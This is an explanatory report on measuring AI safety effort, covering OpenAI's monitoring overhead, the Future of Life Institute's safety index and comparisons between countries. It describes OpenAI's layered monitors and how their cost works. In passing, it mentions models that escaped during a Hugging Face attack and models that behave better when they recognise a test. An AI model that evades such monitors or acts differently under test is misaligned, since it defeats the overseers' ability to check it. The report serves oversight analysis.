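A second, unrelated figure of 20% appeared in August 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing. Detectors that use little computing power first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. If a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

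OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, with a good deal of variation between kinds of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether to answer a customer or to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. The rest of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to adjusting the model. If inference took up 60% of a run's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 12% to the run's total.

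In August, OpenAI required monitoring of its more capable models during reinforcement learning and evaluations in which they could use tools, for example to run code. It extended this requirement to all tool use by Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

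By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The total cost of monitoring could therefore have increased several-fold since August, even if the overhead had stayed at 20%.

### Comparing the percentages on 100 units

Suppose a developer now has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. It had 25 units when it made a pledge like OpenAI's, and it now monitors 15 units of inference. The table applies the three published percentages to this developer.

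| Percentage | What it is a percentage of | Size of that base | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, 2023) | Computing power secured when the company made the pledge | 25 | 5 |
| 6% (Anthropic's estimate, 2026) | Research computing power in one week | 60 | 3.6 |
| 20% (OpenAI's monitoring, 2026) | Inference computing power being monitored | 15 | 3 |

The two 20% figures represent different amounts of computing power, and the 6% figure represents a larger amount than one of them. If the company extended its monitoring from 15 units of inference to 50, the monitoring would use 10 units instead of 3, but the percentage would still be 20%. None of the three percentages is the share of all computing power that goes to safety.

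Adding up the last column would also be a mistake. The 5 units and the 3.6 units might be the same chips, since a team working on alignment under the pledge would also be doing safety research. The monitors may cover some of those experiments. The figures also measure different things: the first is a promise, the second an estimate of past use, and the third the computing power needed to run a safeguard.

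Measuring a shift of computing power from training to safety would require yet another base. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the company slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs to speed up work on safeguards, but its longer post from the same week does not say how much computing power moved. Suppose the imaginary company announced that it was moving 10% from training to safety, and that training used 40 of its 60 research units. If it meant 10% of training, safety would gain 4 units. If it meant 10% of the company's full 100 units, safety would gain 10. Either way, the announcement would give the change but not the amount safety had before. A gain of 4 units would double the computing power for safety if the company had already been using 4, and multiply it by five if it had been using only 1.

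A developer could remove most of this confusion by publishing its total computing power alongside the amounts used for safety research, monitoring and customers over the same period. If it won't reveal the total for competitive reasons, it could still give each amount as a percentage of the total, which would at least make the amounts comparable with one another. Proposals that developers devote a minimum share of their resources to safety also need to specify the base, since 10% could be generous or trivial depending on what is counted.

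### Why a larger cost need not mean more safety

Costs measure effort, and the same protection can cost very different amounts. Monitoring with cheap detectors and expensive investigators shows why. Let c be the cost of the detectors as a fraction of the computing power being monitored, e the fraction of activity that they pass on, and k the cost of investigating that activity compared with the cost of producing it. The overhead is

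h = c + ek.

Suppose the detectors use 2% as much computing power as the activity they monitor and pass on 3% of that activity for investigation, and an investigation takes six times as much computing power as the activity it examines. The overhead is then 2% + (3% × 6) = 20%. If engineers improve the detectors so that they pass on only 1.5% of activity, without missing any more real violations, the overhead falls to 11%. The developer then appears to have cut the computing power it gives to safety almost in half, although the models are as well guarded as before.

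The overhead could also rise for a bad reason. If a new model misbehaved so often that the detectors passed on 5% of its activity, the overhead would reach 32%. The cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack is ambiguous in the same way, because OpenAI would have spent less if its models had never escaped.

Research has a similar problem, because the first experiments are often the most useful. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share it devotes to safety research. Doubling that share would then speed up learning by only about a fifth. Nobody has measured the real relationship, but twice as many chips probably wouldn't produce twice as much knowledge, especially for a team short of people or ideas.

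Conversely, a team that has too little computing power to run its most important experiment may learn a great deal from a modest increase, as Fortune's sources implied about the Superalignment team. A funder who saw the same rise in spending at two developers could not tell which case applied.

A better measure is possible, at least for monitoring. A developer could plant harmful actions in the activity that its monitors examine and publish the fraction they catch along with the overhead. If that fraction held steady, a fall in overhead would mean that the system had become more efficient, while a rise would mean that the developer was using more resources for the same protection.

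## Scoring the safeguards that developers have in place

Because spending on safety doesn't guarantee protection, several organisations grade developers' safeguards and the policies behind them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the most detailed of these scorecards, gave no company a grade above C+. The meaning of that grade depends on what the graders looked at.

### Four things a score may record

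| What the score records | Question it answers | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Has the developer adopted a policy or safeguard? | A published document |
| Compliance | Do its staff do what the policy requires? | Audits, records of decisions, complaints from employees |
| Effectiveness | Does the safeguard prevent the harm? | Attempts by testers to defeat it |
| Coverage | Does it apply to all the developer's models, including old ones and those that only staff use? | A list of models and the safeguards on each |

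Suppose a developer's policy requires a filter on every model to block requests for help with making weapons. Testers find that the filter blocks 95% of such requests on the newest model. But staff never added it to an older model, which still receives 20% of the requests and blocks none of them. Overall, the developer blocks 76% of these requests, and none from people who know to use the older model. Someone who scored the written policy would give the developer full marks, and someone who tested only the newest model would give it 95%.

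The Future of Life Institute reports gaps in three developers' safeguards. Its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so its staff could follow the policy exactly and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI lets outsiders test its models, but it disclosed that this testing finished only after broad use inside the company, so the tests did not protect against anything that went wrong during that use.

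### How the index produces a grade

The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, now publishes the index twice a year. It chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition after considering how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in new models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

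The institute then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, the company's response to incidents and military use of its models.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers how well the company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.
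- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on regulation.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public sources such as research papers, policy documents and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

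Seven reviewers read the evidence. Most are academics in machine learning or AI governance, and one leads a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, not per indicator, and graded only domains within their expertise. They judged companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

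The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. If three reviewers gave a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a D (1.0), its score for that domain would be 2.1. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

The institute appears to convert scores to letter grades by rounding down. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it gets a C in the report's tables, although it gets a C+ in the text.

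### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
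| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between adjacent developers in the ranking is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01, so their order is not meaningful.

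Existential Safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling the systems they were trying to build, and that these three scored above the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

In Risk Assessment, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. Such a trial compares how well people can do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. A year earlier, the institute had praised Anthropic as the only company to run such trials for biological risks. The reviewers also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

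The Current Harms grades reflect events as well as test results. xAI failed partly because people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work but credited the company for refusing to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers' most serious finding about commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. According to the institute, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause regardless of what others did with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

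A commitment that depends on others can still be useful. The contract that three of the five developers could sign in the earlier example obliged each of them to act when the others did. The clauses that the reviewers criticise instead excuse a developer from acting when a competitor does not. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises.

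A developer could reasonably object to an unconditional promise to pause, because pausing alone might do little good if a less careful rival took the lead. This objection would be more persuasive if the companies had agreed on a joint promise. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, but the institute points out that they did not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

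The grades barely reflect the weaker pledges. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote in the same edition that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade probably rose because the new framework was more detailed, and reviewers praised its definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review. A policy can describe risks more thoroughly while requiring less of the company, and a single grade combines the two.

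Pledges also don't reliably predict what developers will do. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never fulfilled its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause but later chose to delay training its next model. A score based on written commitments would have been too high for OpenAI and too low for Anthropic.

### Why the editions do not form a clean trend

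The table compares the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* with the latest scores.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
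| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

According to the web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies and had seven reviewers and the same number of domains.

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between the last two editions, but that was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C. The average score of all companies fell much further, from 1.56 to 1.27. For the eight companies in both editions, the average fell only to 1.39. The rest of the drop came from adding Mistral and does not reflect weaker safeguards at the other companies.

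The indicators also changed between editions. The Summer 2025 edition included two tests of how well models resist attack: a challenge run with Britain's AI Security Institute, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and a security evaluation by Cisco. The next edition's indicators included neither test but added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. Over the same period, OpenAI's grade for Current Harms fell from B to C-.

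*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, attributes much of the general fall in that domain to incidents involving ChatGPT. That could explain OpenAI's grade, but xAI, which has no connection to ChatGPT, also fell from D+ to F. Because the two editions used different indicators, nobody can separate the effect of the incidents from that of the new method. The 2026 edition then added indicators for major incidents and military use.

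A company's grade can change when an indicator moves between domains. In Summer 2025, lobbying counted towards Governance and Accountability. By the winter edition, it had moved to Information Sharing, which grew from six indicators to ten. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- between those editions, and a company with a good record on regulation would lose some governance credit from the move alone.

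Changes in the panel can have a similar effect. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left by the following summer, and one new reviewer had joined. Suppose the six who stayed gave a company an average of 1.9 both times, the two who left had given it an average of 2.6, and the newcomer gave it 1.5. The company's score would fall from 2.08 to 1.84, although neither the company nor any reviewer's opinion of it had changed.

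The safest conclusion is that the same three companies led in all three editions, in the same order. To measure how scores changed, the institute could ask its current reviewers to regrade the evidence from an earlier edition, using the current indicators where that evidence allows. Any remaining difference in scores would be much easier to attribute to changes at the companies.

### Where other ratings agree and differ

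Other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. A company with an excellent written framework could score well even if its staff ignored it. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, so a developer that carefully documented a dangerous model could also score well.

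These instruments partly depend on one another. The institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It also draws on AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked developers' safety research until September 2025, and adds newer work. If SaferAI and the institute both rank a company highly for its framework, they may be making the same judgement from the same documents.

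The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. This count shows how widely the practice has spread, but not how much the frameworks differ. In the institute's index, five of the nine companies have a framework, and their grades for it range from Anthropic's B- to xAI's D.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the whole field. It finds new safety benchmarks and more organisations with responsible AI policies, but concludes that progress is uneven and is not keeping pace with the spread of AI. This agrees with the institute's view that published policies have improved faster than protection has.

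Staff counts are a more independent check because they do not depend on companies' policies. McAleese's estimates of technical safety staff rank Anthropic first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The index has the same top four, but with OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement is some evidence that the index reflects real differences in effort, though it is of little use for judging whether the effort works.

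The sharpest disagreement is between two of the index's own grades, Safety Frameworks and Current Harms. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no published framework, yet both received a C- for Current Harms, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F), which do have one. The five companies with frameworks rank in the same order on both grades, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on Current Harms. Those five alone might suggest that better frameworks lead to less harm.

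Some of this may be due to Chinese regulation, which requires companies to assess security before releasing a model and to label AI-generated content, whether or not they publish a policy. Benchmarks may also have helped, since reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud did better on them than expected. But Ren and colleagues found that about half of such benchmarks mostly track general capability.

### Reviewer agreement and weighting

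If reviewers grading the same evidence disagree widely, a score depends on who is on the panel. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure the disagreement. The earlier grades of B, C+ and D average 2.1, the same as C, C and C+, so a reader sees a C in both cases.

In the published comments, reviewers differed on companies with no known whistleblowing policy. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that there were no reports of retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that employees had nothing to complain about or were afraid to complain.

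A rough calculation shows how much disagreement among reviewers could affect the scores. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, about two steps on the letter scale. The standard error of a domain score is then 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. If errors in the six domains were independent, the standard error of the overall score would be about 0.11. It would be larger if some reviewers were harsh in every domain.

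On those assumptions, OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is far too small to interpret. Comparisons between companies within one edition are more reliable, because a harsh reviewer lowers every company's score. The gap between the top three and the rest would remain under almost any plausible amount of disagreement among reviewers.

The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers. With only seven reviewers, people might still guess who gave which grade, and confidentiality may help reviewers be candid about powerful companies. But even publishing just the average spread would help readers judge how large a difference in grades must be to take seriously.

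The choice of weights turns out to matter less for the ranking than for the scores. Because the index averages domains equally, Information Sharing counts for as much as Current Harms. Recalculating the overall scores from the published letters without Information Sharing leaves the order of the top four unchanged, and so does leaving out Existential Safety. Without Existential Safety, however, Anthropic's score rises from 2.55 to 2.80 on this calculation, which would give it a B-. (The calculation starts from 2.55 instead of the published 2.66 because the letters are rounded down.)

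Ranking by Current Harms alone changes the order more. Anthropic stays first, but Meta drops from fourth to joint sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A funder who cares mainly about harm already happening should therefore look at that column, and one worried about losing control of future systems should look at Existential Safety. Neither learns much from the average, where a good grade in one domain can also offset a failure in another.

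### Credit for disclosure

The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell from its evidence whether a company has poor safeguards or says little about them. It cannot check most company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also leaves out some important safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare.

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks of how models behave. If a reviewer gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, those four would account for about 7% of the overall score, and the Information Sharing domain would account for 17%. Reviewers can choose other weights, but most of what they read concerns documents, commitments and disclosures.

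The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not answer. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering also gives reviewers information they can credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators.

Two companies answered only one of the two surveys. xAI answered the winter survey but not the next one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta answered only the later survey, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Answering probably helps a company's score, but it is unclear from these results by how much. xAI's governance grade fell from D to F, but so did the grades of DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, and Z.ai, which answered both. Reviewers may have become stricter about missing evidence, or the companies' practices may have worsened.

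There is a good argument for giving disclosure some credit. If a company publishes its tests, outsiders can find mistakes in them and other developers can copy the best ones, so disclosure contributes to the collective good. But disclosure is different from preventing harm, and reporting the two separately would show whether a low score meant that a company had bad safeguards or had not disclosed good ones.

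### The index makers' views and the companies' replies

The institute campaigns for regulation of AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, has said AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. In Cumming's press release, for instance, the reviewer Stuart Russell asks companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million. A reviewer who applied that standard would fail every company on Existential Safety.

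The institute's views also influence the choice of indicators. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, and a company could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with the proposed ban. If a reviewer gave the ten Information Sharing indicators equal weight, moving from the lowest to the highest mark on this one would raise a company's overall score by 0.07, enough to turn OpenAI's C into a C+.

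The institute answers that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gave them all the same evidence. It also publishes its indicators and sources, so critics can dispute particular judgements. If the reviewers share a concern about catastrophe, that would probably lower every developer's grade more than it would change their order. The institute could test this by recruiting a few reviewers who think catastrophic risks are exaggerated and comparing their rankings with the others'.

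Mistral, which came last, objected to the method. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models. It said business users can build the controls they need into such models, and that independent scrutiny of them is a check on the power of a few companies. According to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral also said the framework did not suit its approach. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times without getting an answer to its survey.

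Mistral's objection has some merit. A test of monitoring will count against a developer that publishes its weights, and businesses that use the model may add good controls that the index doesn't measure. But a criminal who downloads the model has no reason to add any, so outsiders need to know what the model can do before it is released. Publishing weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a whistleblowing policy or testing for dangerous capabilities, and Mistral failed in those domains too. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also release open models, did better on Current Harms.

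Tegmark sees the survey response as a sign of progress, since more than half the companies now take part and few showed any interest at first. The companies that don't take part may still object to the method, but without their answers the institute has to rely on what others have published.

### Testing whether safeguards work

Organisations such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test safeguards by trying to defeat them, which provides evidence that reading policies cannot. In a typical test, skilled people try to make a model do something its developer forbids. They record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes, and the developer can fix any weaknesses they find before they try again.

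Suppose two developers have identical policies against helping with cyberattacks. Testers take one hour to find a way around the first developer's safeguards, and it works for 80% of forbidden requests. They need 30 hours to get around the second developer's safeguards, and their method works for only 10%. Both developers would get the same score for their policies, although the second developer's model would be much harder to abuse.

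Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better during a test. This matters most for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour. A separate filter that scans every request for certain content would work the same way whether or not the model recognised the test.

A result also applies only to the version the testers examined and the attacks they tried. A developer might update the model a week later, and criminals might find a method the testers missed. Testers who depend on a developer for income or access may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure. The institute's reviewers were concerned that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and that other companies disclose too little about whether testers are free to publish.

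A scorecard would make better use of tests like these if it reported effectiveness alongside the other three measures instead of averaging all four. An entry for a weapons filter might state that the policy is public, that an auditor found the filter in place for 19 of the last 20 releases, that testers needed 30 hours to get past it, and that it covers 85% of the developer's usage. A customer could then see that the uncovered 15% of usage deserved attention first, which they could not learn from a grade of B.

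## Comparing countries

Scorecards grade companies, but governments negotiating over AI safety would also like to know whether other countries are doing their share. To compare countries, someone first has to assign safety work to them, and much of it belongs to more than one. A paper can have authors on three continents, and Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. A law can also protect people outside the country that passed it. If a European rule leads an American developer to fix a fault in a model it sells worldwide, users in Brazil benefit too.

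### Which country gets the credit for a paper

Whole and fractional counting, the two ways of crediting a paper to institutions, also work for countries. The steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* has 14 members at institutions in four countries. If they wrote a paper together, the two methods would give the following national totals.

| Country | Authors | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
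|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| United States | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Singapore | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 1 |

If a paper has authors from four countries, including Canada and China, whole counting gives each country credit for one paper. Canada gets as much credit as China, and the total counts the paper four times. Fractional counting divides the credit among the countries, so the total stays at one. A third method credits only the first author's country, so the other three get nothing.

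The choice of what to count affects both totals and rankings. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found 389 papers with an author in the United States but only 337 with a first author there. Britain contributed to more papers than China (79 compared with 60), but China had more authors.

As with institutions, fractional counting is better for comparing how much research each country supplies, while whole counting is more useful for seeing how much of the field a country's researchers take part in.

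Both methods need a rule for assigning authors to countries. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, named ByteDance's Responsible AI team as one of 11 key Chinese research groups. However, it left ByteDance off a chart of where the groups work, because researchers in the United States had done the relevant research. That research would count as Chinese under a rule based on the company's nationality, but as American under one based on where the researchers work.

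### Research in the United States and China

The best-known national figures come from the Georgetown database behind ETO's counts. According to Semafor, American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, of which 5% were about safety. China's share was 1%. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what either country does now.

The share of a country's AI research that is about safety reflects its priorities better than the amount of safety work it does. In ETO's count for 2017 to 2022, 40% of safety articles had American authors, 19% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. Americans therefore contributed to a little over three times as many safety articles as Chinese researchers did, although the ratio of the American safety share to the Chinese one was five to one. Rounding makes that five-to-one ratio very approximate, but China's large output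 of other AI research also lowers its safety share.

That effect has probably grown. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China produced about 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12%. If the two countries had published equal numbers of safety papers that year, safety's share of AI publications would have been three times as high in the United States as in China. A government would then find the countries tied if it measured how much safety research each supplies, but the United States far ahead if it measured how much priority each gives it.

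In ETO's data, Chinese authors contributed to 12% of all safety articles and 20% of the most-cited tenth. American authors contributed to 40% of all safety articles and 58% of the most-cited tenth. About 17% of articles with a Chinese author reached the top tenth, slightly more than the 15% of articles with an American author. Some articles had authors in both countries, so these figures do not describe two separate bodies of work.

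ETO omits articles published only in Chinese, which could bias the Chinese share in either direction. In a hypothetical case, the database holds 100,000 Chinese AI articles, 1% of them about safety, and omits another 50,000 that have no English title or abstract. If 4% of the missing articles were about safety, the true share would be 2%. For the true share to reach the American 5%, 13% of the missing articles would have to be about safety. The omission could therefore explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if safety research were unusually concentrated in Chinese-language journals.

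The American share is lower in later releases, down from 40% to 21% in the table covering 2019 to 2024. Some of this fall may be real, but changes in ETO's records between releases could account for much of it.

Concordia AI's count is narrower and closer to the concerns of people who worry about advanced AI. It includes papers with a substantial Chinese contribution only if they study large models or AI models for scientific research. Chinese researchers published an average of nearly 15 such safety papers a month in the six months before the May 2024 report, up from 6 a month in the preceding seven months, for a total of about 130 in just over a year. ETO's 12% comes to about 3,600 articles over six years, a higher rate mainly because its definition covers far more research.

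Concordia AI also notes that the Chinese term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers security as well. Its own count excludes work on protecting data and model weights. A Chinese ministry could truthfully report a large *anquan* budget that paid mostly for data protection and the control of online content, and a translator could render the whole amount as spending on "AI safety".

In July 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the national survey. In October, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reported that technical safety research in China was still growing, but that independent organisations had "basically no money". Chinese law requires charities to register with the state and work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard for a wealthy donor to build independent safety groups as donors have in the United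 States. The work therefore depends on the government, universities and companies, including firms that sell safety services, so a comparison of philanthropic grants would miss nearly all of it.

### What government institutes spend

Budgets look easier to compare than papers, because each government institute belongs to one country. A column in Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. It puts the budget of the equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million a year.

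Britain's annual budget is less than nine times the American one, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. Comparing the full £240 million with the American annual figure would overstate the ratio at about 31, because the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at the current rate of spending. Even the lower ratio is uncertain, because it comes from an opinion column, not the governments' accounts. One budget might include computing power or grants to outside researchers that the other government pays for through a different department.

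McAleese estimated that the institute had 50 technical full-time equivalents, so the British figure works out at £1.3 million for each of them. Either his estimate was too low or most of the money goes on other things, such as computing power, grants and non-technical staff. The institute could settle this by publishing a breakdown.

China has no directly comparable budget. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, but it is a coalition of existing organisations and does not appear to be set up to test models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its own budget would exclude its members' spending, so a low figure would not show that China does little testing.

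An institute's budget also covers only a small part of the safety work a country supplies. By the rough estimate, Anthropic's safety research used at least $270 million of computing power in half a year, more than three times the British institute's annual budget. A table of public budgets would put the United States far behind Britain, even though most of the leading developers are American. The table would still be useful for comparing how much each government pays to check developers' work, because a government cannot rely on companies to report their own failures.

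Grants across borders also make countries harder to compare. If the British institute pays a university in California to study deception in models, the Frascati rules assign the research to the United States, where it takes place, and record the money as coming from abroad. Britain could pay for a lot of research that appears in another country's total.

### The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment

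The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) tries to compare countries by how well prepared they are to address the risks of advanced AI, rather than by adding up papers or money. Published in November 2026, it uses public information up to 31 August 2026. It covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. The other 11 include China, Brazil, India and Ethiopia.

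The assessment rates countries on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. Assessors looked for evidence on each question in laws, official websites and similar sources, then placed the country in one of five tiers on each indicator (S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest).

The indicator for reporting incidents and near misses uses six facts:

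| Fact about the country | Needed for Tier S | Needed for Tier A |
|---|---|---|
| It has an official channel for reporting AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| The law or formal rules require people to report them | Yes | Yes |
| Officials have published records of handling particular incidents since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Institutions have formal arrangements for sharing reports or notifying the public | Yes | No |
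| Reporting covers near misses | Yes, or the fact below | No |
| Officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases | Yes, or the fact above | No |

A country is in Tier B if it has a reporting channel, a duty to report or an arrangement for sharing reports. A country with none of these can still be in Tier C if it has official records of particular incidents or official responses to them. The World Internet Conference treats Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and reports how many countries reach them.

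| Dimension | Results in Tier S or A | Most widespread arrangement | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 countries) | Resources and oversight for governing AI (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and holding joint exercises (7) |
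| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Governing data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries are thus better at writing standards and joining international bodies than at controlling deployment or learning from failures. Only 6 of the 24 have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Even those six may not collect near misses, because Tier A does not require it, and a country can reach even Tier S without doing so if officials have responded to incidents in public databases.

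### Arrangements that exist and arrangements that work

Several of the assessment's indicators require evidence of enforcement, investigations or exercises since 2024, so a government cannot reach the higher tiers on those indicators just by passing a law. A strong result on one fact also cannot make up for the absence of another that the tier requires, as it could in the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses averages.

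That strictness can hide large differences within a tier. A country that meets every condition for incident reporting except an official AI channel gets a B, as does a country that has only set up such a channel, even if nobody uses it. A country with excellent rules but no incidents to handle would also get a B, because Tier A requires records of handling them.

The amount of safety work in a country hardly affects its grades. One fact the assessors check is whether a government funds safety research, so £66 million and $10 million could both count as a "yes". They also set no minimum number of papers. A country whose universities and companies published thousands of safety papers would get a C for research if its government had no safety research programme, risk framework or official report. The assessors also give credit for publishing the results of adversarial tests, whether the tests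 found a model well protected or easy to abuse.

The World Internet Conference acknowledges a further problem with relying on public evidence. A "no" means only that the assessors found nothing in the sources they searched, and confidential reporting may leave no public record. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that since 2025 China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The assessors also exclude general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, so a country with an effective confidential system under such rules could get no credit on this indicator.

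Counting countries also has the same problem as whole counting. The assessors apply EU regulations to France, Germany and Italy separately, so one new EU regulation could improve the results of three countries, an eighth of the sample, whereas a US federal law could improve the results of only one.

### Who wrote the assessment

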